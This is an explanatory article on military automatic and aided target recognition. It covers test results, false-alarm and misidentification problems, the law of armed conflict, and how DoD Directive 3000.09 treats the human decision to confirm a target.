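# Aided Target Recognition: Why Militaries Kept a Human to Confirm the Target

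## What automatic and aided target recognition do

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and names military targets in data from a sensor, usually a thermal camera or an imaging radar. Aided target recognition (AiTR) uses the same kind of software to mark possible targets for a person, who makes the final decision. In *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs*, Ratches, Walters and colleagues (1997) reviewed the results of US Army tests of more than 75 such systems. They judged that acceptable autonomous operation was still out of reach and described aided recognition as the "less ambitious" current objective.

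A fire-and-forget missile that locks on after launch uses automatic recognition. It leaves the launcher before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has found a target. In flight, the seeker's software finds candidate vehicles, selects one, follows it, chooses the point to hit and steers the missile there. No one needs to see the image. In a tank with an aided gunsight, the software only draws a box around a warm shape on the gunner's display, perhaps with the word "tank" beside it. The gunner judges whether the shape is a tank, whose tank it is and whether to fire.

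The box is a cue, a general term for any mark, sound, vibration or list entry that directs an operator to a possible target. Confirmation means that the gunner accepts the cued object as a target, either before deciding to fire or as part of that decision. Both weapons could run the same recognition code, but the missile would hit an object it misidentified, whereas a gunner who caught the gunsight's error would lose a few seconds.

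### Two terms that overlap

Ratches and colleagues (1997) define ATR, in the strict sense, as detecting, classifying, recognizing and identifying an object without human intervention. AiTR is the subset in which a human "makes some of the decisions". The system annotates the object and the human confirms that the annotation is right, which leaves the human more time for other work. This definition leaves some decisions to the machine, but it is unclear which. In *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, Ratches (2011) gives the observer, at least in principle, the final decision about whether an annotation is true, whether it matters and what to do about it.

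Older documents use the term ATR more loosely. In the 1980s the Automatic Target Recognizers Working Group adopted a definition that covered both "autonomous" and "aided" recognition, and Dougherty (2005) still used it in *Automatic Target Recognition*, a study for the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board. By that definition the gunsight is also an ATR system, so readers of test reports from those years have to check whether a person worked with the software. Bruce Schachter's textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* says that most ATR systems are aided systems in the broader context. Usage is still inconsistent. The Doolittle Institute's *Research Area 3*, a call for research on weapon seekers, lists automatic, autonomous and aided recognition side by side, and also uses ATR for "autonomous target reacquisition".

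### Four levels of discrimination

"Recognition" in these names is also a technical term for one of four levels at which a person or program can tell objects apart. Suppose a T-72, a Soviet-designed tank, stands at the edge of a field. Detection means telling that something other than background is there. Classification, in the Army's usage, means telling that it has tracks rather than wheels. Recognition means telling that it is a tank rather than, say, an armored personnel carrier. Identification means telling that it is a T-72 rather than an American M1.

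Each level requires a sharper image than the last. In the 1950s John Johnson worked out how many line pairs (one dark and one light bar, just distinguishable) a sensor must resolve across an object's narrowest dimension before a human viewer can do each task. Detection takes one pair, recognition four and identification eight. Doubling the distance halves the number of pairs the sensor can resolve across the object. In perfectly clear air, a viewer who can just detect the T-72 at 8 kilometers would therefore have to come within 2 kilometers to recognize it and within 1 kilometer to identify it. Many cues will therefore mark objects that the operator cannot yet name from the same image.

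Ratches adds a level above identification, "fingerprinting", which means finding one particular vehicle, such as the car that planted a roadside bomb. The meanings of these terms vary between programs. Schachter describes one program in which a person on foot counted as "identified" once the system had established that he was carrying a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a base, identification might mean giving the person's name. Identification in the Army's sense also doesn't establish whose side a vehicle is on, because a T-72 may belong to an enemy or to a NATO army.

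### From image to annotation

To label an object, the software first cleans the image by removing noise, correcting dead pixels and steadying the picture. It then quickly scans the whole scene for candidate regions, patches that contain something of about the right size and contrast. Only these regions go on to the slower comparison that produces a name. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classic form of this design for radar images to a system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993. Its prescreening stage discarded ground that obviously held no target, its discrimination stage separated real targets from natural objects, and its classification stage named what remained.

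Dividing the work this way saves computing time, but a tank that the fast pass drops never reaches the classifier. The fast pass can drop fewer targets by sending on more candidates. Schachter compares two prescreeners that both catch 95 percent of targets. To do so, one has to send on its 8 strongest candidates per image and the other its 64 strongest.

Engineers have changed the comparison step most. In the early 1980s, a typical program traced an object's outline and calculated a few features from it, such as the perimeter or the ratio of height to length. Designers had chosen these features largely by intuition. The program treated the resulting numbers as a point in a "feature space" and used a statistical rule to decide whether the point lay in the part of that space assigned to tanks. From the late 1980s, many programs instead compared each candidate region with stored pictures of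 known targets, called templates, after adjusting for distance and viewing angle. The program labeled the region according to the best match and scored it by how close that match was.

Current systems mostly use neural networks that learn their own features from labeled examples. Some find and classify targets in a single stage, such as the thermal-image detector that Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) present in *YOLOatr*. According to the paper, thermal images remain hard because distance, low resolution, weather and deliberate concealment make vehicles of the same type look different and vehicles of different types look alike.

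A network that learns its own features can learn them from the background as well as from the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR, a standard public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, with the vehicle blacked out so that only a thin frame of surrounding ground remained. The network still identified the vehicle correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 99 percent for a network that saw the whole image. Evidently the ground around each type of vehicle was distinctive enough to identify it.

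That helps only while the ground stays the same. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, a network given whole images scored 97 percent in the scenes where it had trained and 23 percent in new ones. A network given only the vehicle scored 31 percent in the new scenes, so the background had lowered the first network's score there. Shaya's numbers come from still radar images, not a gunner's thermal sight, but they suggest that a label of "tank" may depend partly on the background.

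The chain ends with an annotation on the operator's display, usually a box and a name, sometimes with a score. The operator who checks it may have poorer data than the software had. In one of Schachter's examples, the software receives images with 14 bits per pixel at 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. The score can also mislead. A value of 0.8 for "tank" often rests on the assumption that tanks, trucks and personnel carriers were all equally likely before the sensor collected any data, which may be far from true in a given place.

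### Thresholds, false alarms and clutter

Detection probability is the share of real targets that the software marks. A program that marked every pixel would score 100 percent, so testers also measure the false-alarm rate, which is the number of non-targets marked per unit of area or angle searched. For airborne systems, they count false alarms per square kilometer. A ground sight pointed toward the horizon covers no definite area, so they count per square degree of view. A square degree covers about one square meter at 60 meters and roughly 2,500 square meters at 3 kilometers.

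Testers have to agree on a rule for counting false alarms, because one rock in a video feed can count as 30 false alarms a second or as a single false alarm.

The software scores every candidate and reports only those above a threshold, so the threshold affects both the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. Because some rocks score higher than some tanks, no threshold can separate all the tanks from all the rocks. Dougherty gives the example of telling boys from girls by height alone. A threshold of 6 feet 3 inches picks out 5 percent of the boys and none of the girls. At 6 feet 1 inch it picks out 20 percent of the boys and 1 percent of the girls, and a threshold low enough to catch 99 percent of the boys also catches 90 percent of the girls. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for all thresholds, with detection probability on the vertical axis and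 false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis.

Dougherty also gives two points from the curve measured for radar software of the time on images with 0.3-meter resolution. The table applies them to an imaginary search of 100 square kilometers containing ten tanks. Its last line gives the cue precision, the share of cues that point to real targets.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.9 | 0.5 |
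| False alarms per square kilometer | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tanks marked | 9 | 5 |
| Tanks missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 100 | 2 |
| Cue precision | 8% | 71% |

At the low threshold, an analyst would check 109 cues to confirm nine tanks, while at the high threshold there would be only seven cues to check, but the system would miss half the tanks. Precision also depends on how rare the targets are, which the ROC curve does not show. If the same area held a single tank, the low threshold would produce about a hundred false cues and at most one true one.

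Moving the threshold only moves the user along the curve. A better sensor or algorithm, or an easier scene, raises the whole curve, and camouflage lowers it. Each curve holds for one processor, one set of training images and one set of test scenes, a dependence Ratches calls the bane of the technology. A change in the target's condition or the background can change the result, so a threshold that gave one false alarm per square kilometer in the test may give a different number in the field.

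Much of that uncertainty comes from clutter, which is everything in a scene that may be mistaken for a target. What counts as clutter depends on the target. Ratches and colleagues point out that a thermal image of a desert in the United States is full of clutter for someone looking for men, because cacti look like men, but has almost none for someone looking for vehicles. They had found no way to measure clutter, and trained observers instead rated scenes as low, medium or high. Schachter suspects that the search for a measure is circular, because a program that measured clutter would have to distinguish targets from things that resemble them, and would therefore be a target recognizer itself.

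For the levels above detection, testers use a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true type of vehicle and a column for each type that the software reported. In one row from the Army's tests, software choosing among eight types identified M60 tanks correctly 17 percent of the time and mistook them for M163s, which are tracked anti-aircraft guns, 19 percent of the time. Human observers identified the M60 correctly 77 percent of the time. When the software only had to choose between a tank, a personnel carrier and a truck, it was right about the M60 67 percent of the time. The matrix leaves out vehicles that the software failed to detect.

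### Where recognition fits in an engagement

The US military divides an attack on a target into six steps, colloquially called the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the list grew out of an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force Chief of Staff, named the first four steps; "engage" and "assess" came later.

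Dougherty describes what recognition software can do in each step. In "find" it can search for listed types of target or draw attention to anything unusual. In "fix" it can identify what the search has found and work out the location, and in "track" it can help follow the object as it moves. In "engage" it can find the target again for the weapon and guide the last part of the flight. By then the search area is so small that false alarms are unlikely, so the user can set a low detection threshold. In "assess" it might help judge the damage.

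"Target" is the only step in which Dougherty sees no direct role for ATR. It involves designating an object as a target and choosing what to do to it, which the study treats as strictly a human decision, even where software has picked the object out. An aided gunsight fits this scheme well because the gunner confirms the target in this step. A missile that locks on after launch fits badly because, although a person decides to attack before launch, the seeker selects the particular vehicle in flight and so performs part of the "target" step.

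Planning software now also addresses this step. In September 2026 the chief executive of Smack Technologies, a US defense startup, said that its modeling tool would help commanders decide which targets to strike and in what order (Terrill, 2026, *Defense startup's AI aims to make every munition count*).

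## Why recognition software was not trusted to fire alone

Between 1997 and 2011, US government scientists and advisers reviewed recognition software three times. Each time they concluded that it could help a person find targets but was not ready to choose them alone. The software improved a good deal over those years, but the reviewers still had doubts because even the better programs made errors, and it was hard to predict how often.

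### Software and people on the same images

The US Army tested recognition software in a laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, and nearly every processor the Defense Department developed went through it at least once. Much of the testing used a model landscape at a scale of 400 to 1. According to Ratches and colleagues, the staff hand-painted model vehicles, rocks and trees so that the negative of a television picture resembled a thermal image. In several experiments, programs did equally well on the model and on matching thermal images of real vehicles. The model also let testers run programs written years apart on the same scene.

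The programs of the early 1980s, which traced outlines and calculated features from them, detected at most 70 percent of targets in low clutter and were little better than chance at classifying the ones they found. They also gave an unacceptable number of false alarms in all but the emptiest scenes, so the testers left clutter out of the 1984 and 1986 trials. Template matching, which followed in the late 1980s, raised detection to about 80 percent in low to medium clutter and greatly improved recognition, but false alarms stayed high.

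Clare Walters, who gathered most of these data, also compared the software with people. She tested both on the same images, which contained fairly little clutter. The people had to name a type for every vehicle they found and could not answer "don't know." The programs included an outline-tracing classifier, several template matchers and an optical correlator. The naming scores in the table cover only vehicles already detected.

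| | Software: mean (range) | People: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 0.688 (0.604–0.869) | 0.683 (0.52–0.833) |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.195 (3.532–13.323) | 0.234 (0.017–0.9) |
| Correct type out of three | 0.705 (0.541–0.732) | 0.663 (0.343–0.798) |
| Correct type out of eight | 0.289 (0.268–0.353) | 0.586 (0.298–0.814) |

People and software found almost the same share of the vehicles, but the software gave 35 times as many false alarms. Over a view 10 degrees wide and 2 degrees high, the average program gave about 164 false alarms and the average person gave 5. Even the program with the fewest false alarms gave nearly four times as many as the person with the most. Raising the software's threshold would have reduced its false alarms but also lowered its detection rate, which was only about equal to that of people. In earlier experiments, observers were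 told to respond only when they were certain, which keeps false alarms down. If Walters's observers worked the same way, their caution should also have made them miss more vehicles, yet they found about as many as the software did.

The software could tell a tank from a personnel carrier or a truck about as well as people could, but it was worse at finer distinctions. With eight vehicle types to choose from, where guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, the programs averaged 29 percent correct and people 59 percent. Multiplying these averages by the detection figures suggests that, of 100 vehicles in a scene, the software would find and correctly name roughly 20, and people roughly 40. Firing a weapon often requires the finer distinction, because both sides have tanks. Ratches and colleagues cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which troops were hit by their own side's fire, as evidence that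 armies needed a reliable way to identify vehicles.

These results suggest that software can search for targets, and a person can then reject the false alarms and identify what remains. Software detects as much as a person, works many times faster and never tires. Ratches and colleagues expected roughly this division of work. They thought software would be faster than people but less accurate, and they hoped that a person with software could handle more tasks, or harder ones, than a person alone. At the time there was no formal measure of the gain. By 2011 Ratches could cite tests in which people with aided recognition acquired targets in about a tenth of the time that people needed alone.

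The same table shows the limits of this arrangement. A person who looks only at the cues can reject a false one but cannot recover a vehicle that the software missed, and the average program missed almost one in three. The people were not very reliable either. They misnamed two in five vehicles when choosing among eight types, and the worst of them did no better than the average program.

People and software made different mistakes. Both often confused the M163 anti-aircraft gun with the M113 personnel carrier, which has the same hull. But people also mistook the M163 for an M2 infantry fighting vehicle a quarter of the time, which the software never did. The software mistook it for a Humvee, a wheeled vehicle, 23 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. Ratches and colleagues thought the two might be using different features of the image. If so, a person has a fair chance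 of catching some of the software's worst errors, at least if the label on the screen does not influence what the person sees.

For a weapon that fires alone, unpredictability was as serious a problem as the error rate. Ratches and colleagues concluded that no one could accurately model how these programs behaved, and that the measurable properties of an image had little relation to how well a program performed on it. The Army therefore had to try a program in each new kind of terrain to learn how well it would work there. A crew using a gunsight can see bad cues and ignore them, but a missile may hit the wrong vehicle before anyone knows the program is failing.

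The most promising remedy in 1997 was to combine sensors. In a desert test, pairing an aircraft's thermal camera with a laser radar or a millimeter-wave radar (which uses very short radio waves) cut false alarms almost tenfold. The idea is that a warm rock and a tank may look alike in a thermal image but rarely have the same shape in a laser image. Even a tenfold cut would have left the average program in Walters's comparison with more than three times as many false alarms as the average person.

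### Vehicles that were not targets

The Air Force's leadership asked its Scientific Advisory Board to study how far the service could move from assisted to fully automated recognition. The panel for the 2005 study, which Dougherty chaired, spent nine days hearing from government laboratories, companies and research centers. It found no "silver bullet" and concluded that the software could aid human judgment but not replace it. It judged that weapons that chose their own targets were not ready because the software raised too many false alarms and made too few correct identifications, and because the processors were too large and used too much power for the weapons. These shortcomings led to legal constraints.

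By then the software was much better than what the Army had tested, at least with radar. Independent evaluators had run several developers' programs on images they had not been shown during development. The radar resolved details of 0.3 meters, and the scenes contained 12 types of military target and 15 other vehicles, seen from several angles, with turrets turned, hatches open and some vehicles partly hidden. With the threshold set low, the programs found 90 percent of the targets, gave about one false alarm per square kilometer from clutter, and named the right type 85 percent of the time. With the threshold set high, they found only half the targets but named the right type up to 95 percent of the time. These figures cannot be compared directly with Walters's because the sensor and the viewpoint were different.

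The evaluators also checked how the programs handled the 15 vehicles that were not targets. When set to find 90 percent of targets, the programs labeled half of these vehicles as one of the military types. They mislabeled 90 percent of those that were about the same size as a target.

This is because such a program labels an object with the best match in its library of known targets. A farm truck is not in the library, but if it is about as long as a missile launcher and reflects radar in a similar way, the match may be close enough for the program to accept. The 85 percent figure covers only vehicles that are in the library. Suppose a road has ten tanks and forty civilian trucks of about the same size. At the rates in the test, the software would mark nine of the tanks, name seven or eight of them correctly, and label 36 of the trucks as military vehicles. Four out of five of its target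 labels would be wrong, even with an identification rate of 85 percent.

This was the panel's most important figure for civilians and friendly forces. If the software mistakes clutter for a target, the weapon hits a bush or a pile of rocks, which wastes it and may give away the attacker. A false label on a vehicle sends the weapon at the people inside, who may be a family, an ambulance crew or an allied platoon. These errors also increase with traffic, so a program that rarely raises false alarms over empty country could be very dangerous near a town. Dougherty complained that most development and testing ignored this problem, and he took the result as a warning against autonomous use near civilians or friendly forces.

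Raising the threshold helped only in part. At the setting that found half the targets, the programs still mistook one in ten non-target vehicles for targets. Dougherty thought the surest remedy was to train the software on examples of civilian and other non-target vehicles, so that a truck would match one of those examples better than it matched a target. Until then, users should look for only a few types of target, accept a lower detection rate and keep a person involved.

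Even with a person checking its output, the software of 2005 was not good enough for every job. The Air Force wanted to use it to screen images from Global Hawk, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone that could photograph more ground than analysts could examine. On the coarser 1-meter images the drone took when covering the most ground, false alarms were up to a hundred times too frequent, so analysts would have received more cues than they had time to check.

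### Why the errors persisted

In 2011 Ratches was more pessimistic about autonomy than he and his colleagues had been in 1997, when they called it unattainable for the time being. He now wrote that full automatic recognition "may be unattainable", or would at best take a long time. Aided recognition was useful in low clutter, but in medium or heavy clutter it gave so many false alarms that a ground crew might switch it off. A crew that believed a false alarm could be worse off than one without the software, because firing at a rock shows the enemy where the shot came from. Ratches adds that most of the evidence on how reliable these systems were is classified, so outsiders have to take part of his judgment on trust.

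He put much of the blame on clutter, which no one could yet measure. Without a measure, a tester cannot certify that a program works up to a certain level of clutter, and a good result in one wood gives little assurance about the next. Clutter had cut the best achievable detection rate by up to 40 percent in the Fort Belvoir tests. Sharper images did not always help, because in heavy clutter the software could not reliably separate the vehicle from neighboring objects.

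The problem was worse from the ground than from the air. An aircraft's instruments measure its altitude, which software can use to calculate the distance to each point in the image and therefore how large a tank should appear there. In a ground sight without a rangefinder, the software has to estimate the distance, often by assuming that the ground is flat, and may then look for a tank of the wrong size.

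Targets vary as much as backgrounds do. A tank has a different outline from every side and with every position of its turret. In a thermal image, it also looks different by day and night, in summer and winter, after rain, and when it has just moved or fired. An enemy can add nets and decoys. These conditions combine, so the number of possible appearances exceeds any set of pictures an army could collect.

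The pictures developers had were often of the wrong things. Military thermal images, and even the specifications of the cameras that took them, were usually classified. University groups with foreign students could not get them, and Ratches reports that the field had to accept algorithms developed on civilian vehicles on American highways. Simulated pictures were no substitute. In one comparison, software found about as many targets in simulated scenes as in real ones but gave a very different number of false alarms, apparently because the artificial backgrounds contained different things that could be mistaken for targets. Dougherty describes a program that collected its library of target images at great expense and then changed its sensor before production. The software did worse with the new sensor because the library's images came from the old one.

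Meanwhile the task was getting harder. During the Cold War, the Army worried about Soviet tank columns coming through the Fulda Gap, a lowland route in Germany, where almost any tracked vehicle would have been hostile. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the target might be a pickup truck or one person in a street. Ratches considered identifying intent, or whether a person means to attack, one of the most difficult tasks of the day. A person's outline doesn't show intent, even with a sharper sensor. He expected aided recognition to mature sooner than automatic recognition because it could leave such decisions to a human.

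### Weapons that kept automatic recognition

Some weapons still used recognition software without human help. Dougherty lists the few systems that had entered service by 2005 and finds that each had a narrow use and limited objectives and had been improved repeatedly. The Tomahawk and the Air Launched Cruise Missile are the clearest cases. In flight, they compare the height profile or an image of the ground below with a stored record. The "target" is a piece of terrain, which does not move and is not deliberately concealed. The missiles use the match only to correct their course, so the software has no part in deciding what to attack.

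The panel also considered terminal guidance, the last part of a weapon's flight, well within the software's ability. By then a person has chosen the target, and the seeker searches only a small area. At one false alarm per square kilometer, a patch 200 meters on a side produces a false alarm in only one of every 25 attacks. That rate covers only clutter, and if a civilian truck is parked in the same patch as the tank, the seeker still has to tell the two apart.

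The Apache attack helicopter's Longbow radar, which took more than ten years to develop, locates and classifies up to 256 targets at once and lists the 16 most important first, according to Northrop Grumman's product page *AN/APG-78 Longbow Fire Control Radar*. The crew then evaluates the targets and decides whether to attack. The accompanying Hellfire missile can do more on its own because its radar seeker can lock on after launch.

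Tests of that missile show how easily a narrow task can widen. The Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) described them in *Longbow Apache*, its report for fiscal year 1999. In mock battles in 1995, helicopters with the new radar and missile were much deadlier than the older model and survived better. But their crews often overrode the automatic choice of firing mode to shoot from behind cover, with the missile locking on only after launch. No one had yet tried this with live missiles. In later trials, the testers planned eight live shots but stopped at the fourth because the software was reporting many unexplained false returns on possible targets. Computer simulations had not revealed the fault.

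The trials also showed that the target position given to the missile became less reliable the farther away the target was, the faster it moved, and the longer the crew waited between locating it and firing. The seeker then had to search more ground and reject more clutter by itself. The crews had good reason to stay behind cover, but this left the seeker with more of the recognition task than the testers had prepared it for.

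For its report *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, collected data on 381 military systems and found 154 in which software supported some part of targeting. In 50 of these, the software aided a person who decided whether to engage. Another 49 could engage without a person's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming missiles and shells that arrive too fast for a person to respond. In 31 systems, the software aided a decision but SIPRI could not determine whether the weapon could also fire alone. The remaining 24 were almost all unarmed. The count leaves out guided missiles, so it understates how many weapons use automatic recognition.

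A few of the missiles that SIPRI describes separately choose their own target within limits. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone searches an assigned area for armored vehicles and can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings by their radar images. Norway's Naval Strike Missile compares the infrared image of a ship with a stored library. Its manufacturer, Kongsberg, puts the chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero, but SIPRI cites only the company for this claim. With both missiles, someone has to judge before launch whether friendly forces or civilians may be in the search area. No one will see the particular vehicle or ship before the missile hits it, so the human decision comes earlier and concerns a place and a period of time.

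Israel's loitering weapons, which circle over an area until they find something to strike, show how much the type of target matters. The Harpy homes in on the signals of air-defense radars and attacks them without human help. An active military radar is far easier to identify than a warm shape at the edge of a field. The Harpy's successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, can also work alone, but SIPRI found that this mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defenses. Against armored vehicles, users seemed to prefer to have an operator watch the target and be able to abort until a few seconds before impact.

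Germany, Britain and the United States also began to develop loitering weapons that could attack on their own, but none got beyond research and development. The reasons SIPRI gives include technical difficulties, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times, an objection that better recognition software alone would not have resolved.

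### What neural networks have changed

When SIPRI published its study, developers used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments, partly because no one could predict how a trained network would react to unfamiliar data. Networks have since come close to solving the older tests, reaching nearly 99 percent accuracy on MSTAR, a 1990s set of radar images of ten military vehicles. The design of that test explains some of their success. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which a network is trained on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and tested on images taken at 15 degrees. The vehicle types are the same, and the network has already seen most of them from nearly every side.

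To make a harder test, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, collected more than 190,000 radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types in five kinds of terrain. When training and test images came from similar conditions, the best of ten methods identified 96.4 percent of the vehicles correctly. When the methods were trained on open ground and tested in a city, a factory site and woodland, the best score was 33.6 percent, and the method that had scored 96.4 percent fell to 19.5. The best score was 43.1 percent when the methods were trained at a shallow viewing angle and tested at steeper ones, and 29.0 percent when the test images showed the vehicles from new sides. Accuracy fell much less when the radar signal itself changed. The best score was 89.2 percent with a new frequency band and 84.6 percent with a new polarization (the orientation of the radar waves). The polarization and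 viewing-angle tests used the same number of training images, so a shortage of images can't explain why scores were so much higher in the polarization test. Some of the 40 types are small cars that differ very little, and a network that only had to separate tanks from trucks would probably lose less accuracy.

Studies of thermal images report similar problems. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) notes that performance often drops severely when conditions change, and *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) finds large differences in place, weather and sensor both within and between the available sets of drone images. Safdar and colleagues attribute the lack of a large labeled set of military thermal images to confidentiality. Every vehicle in the tests on MSTAR and on the 40 civilian types belongs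 to a type that the network saw in training, so the scores do not show how often it would call an unfamiliar truck a tank, which was the error that worried the Advisory Board most.

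## What law and policy require of the human decision

Even a program that identified every vehicle correctly would supply only part of what an attacker needs to know to fire lawfully. The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, it accepts the core duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

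### What a label leaves open

Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which is to attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so correctly labeling it helps a great deal. A pickup truck usually becomes one through its use, for example when it carries ammunition to the front. One truck may therefore be a lawful target while an identical truck is not, and software that relies on shape and heat often cannot tell them apart.

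Even a correct label of "tank" does not establish that an attack would be lawful. Article 41 protects enemies who clearly show that they intend to surrender, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. If the crew of a T-72 climbs out with raised hands, a program trained to find T-72s will keep marking the vehicle. It may also mark a T-72 that burned out the day before, although hitting the wreck would probably give no military advantage.

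The person who confirms the cue may not see the difference either. By Johnson's rule of thumb, a sight that can just recognize a tank resolves four line pairs across the tank's height of a little over two meters. At the same range, it resolves only about one pair across a person half a meter wide, which is enough to notice that something is there but not to see what the person's arms are doing. The gunner would need a closer look, a sharper sensor or a report from someone else.

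No treaty rule gives a percentage for how sure an attacker must be, so a score of 0.8 for "tank" has no fixed legal meaning. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools. Whoever sets the software's threshold, or decides how far to trust its score, chooses how much doubt to accept.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can supply some of the facts, such as where the tank is, how many people are in the open nearby and how far the blast would reach, if it has a model of the warhead. But a thermal camera can't show a family in the cellar of the next farmhouse. The image also doesn't show the military advantage, which depends on what both sides are doing. Destroying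 a tank that is about to fire on a platoon matters more than destroying the same tank in a repair yard. Engineers can train a program to recognize T-72s because people agree on which pictures show one. Assembling a set of strikes marked "excessive" or "not excessive" would be much harder, because people who accept the same facts may still disagree about which label applies.

Article 57 adds a duty of precaution for "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that limit harm to civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. Recognition software can help with verification, for instance by comparing a vehicle with images from a second sensor.

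Calling off an attack requires new information and a way to act on it. A gunner with an aided sight has both until the moment of firing. If a bus pulls up beside the target tank while a missile without a data link is in flight, no one can stop the missile, and the seeker will turn away only if its designers provided for that. The people who launch it have to allow for that risk before launch, by limiting the area the seeker searches and the time it spends in flight. Article 57 does not specify when a person must make the decision, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how early that can be.

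### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of a weapon with recognition software depend heavily on test results. They need to know how often the software labels civilian vehicles as targets, as well as its detection probability and false-alarm rate.

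Good results would still apply only to the conditions tested. A reviewer could reasonably approve a seeker for use in open desert but have no basis for approving it near a town. Retraining the seeker's network on new images may also change the errors it makes, even if the rest of the missile stays the same, so the earlier review may no longer apply.

Article 36 sets no method for the review and does not require a state to publish the result, so outsiders can rarely check how strict a review was. Approving a weapon does not make every attack with it lawful, so the people who plan an attack still have to meet the other legal duties for each target.

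### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after someone switches it on, can choose and attack targets with no more input from "an operator". A weapon that an operator watches and can override also counts, if it can attack without the operator's input. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive appeared, had "a human operator". Dropping "human" made no practical difference, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

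A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find and identify possible targets, cue the operator, rank the selected targets, time the shot and guide the weapon, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. Aided recognition fits this definition closely.

The definition also covers a missile that locks on after launch, provided that the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets. A "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, such as "that column of T-72s", but not a model of tank, as in "any T-72 in the valley". The table applies these definitions to four cases, and its last column shows whether the weapon needs approval from senior Pentagon officials.

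| Weapon and use | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Gunsight that marks tanks for a gunner, who chooses one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Missile fired at a particular tank column, locking on in flight | Semi-autonomous, if the tactics keep other vehicles out of the search | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | Autonomous | No, exempt |
| Loitering weapon that attacks any tank of one model in an area | Autonomous | Yes |

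In the second case, the weapon's class depends on tactics as much as on hardware. The Longbow trials showed that those tactics can fail at long range or after a delay. The seeker may then choose among vehicles that nobody selected.

The directive's central requirement, which applies to both classes, is that designers leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate the weapon. The glossary does not define the phrase. The phrase evidently covers decisions made well before a shot, since the officials who review a design must consider human judgment in planning as well as in use.

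Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each shot. It describes a class of weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how developers can get permission to build and field them. In June 2026, a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in the directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". If "in the loop" means approving each target, no provision in the 2023 text supports the statement. The statement is more defensible if the phrase means only that a person decided to activate the weapon.

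An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its users intended, or else stop or request more input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets". If the algorithms, the targets or the expected surroundings later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. That rule suits recognition software because it can work well on open ground and badly in a city.

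Semi-autonomous weapons and some non-lethal weapons used against equipment are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they strike objects rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Semi-autonomous weapons, including aided gunsights, still need testing and a legal review.

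The directive sets no maximum error rate. It requires developers to minimize failures but defines this as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It leaves the research office to oversee work on minimum standards of reliability.

Its rules for the operator's display are also general. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show which actions are theirs and which are the system's. Operators also need clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that training prepares operators to exercise judgment. None of these rules sets a minimum time for examining a cue or a maximum number of cues per hour, and none requires the display to show the image the software used. A gunsight could therefore comply and still leave the gunner little chance of catching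 an error.

Some recognition software falls outside the directive. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it does not cover a reconnaissance drone that finds a tank and sends the position to an artillery battery. It also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which arguably leaves out planning software of the kind that helped US forces identify targets in Iran in 2026. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

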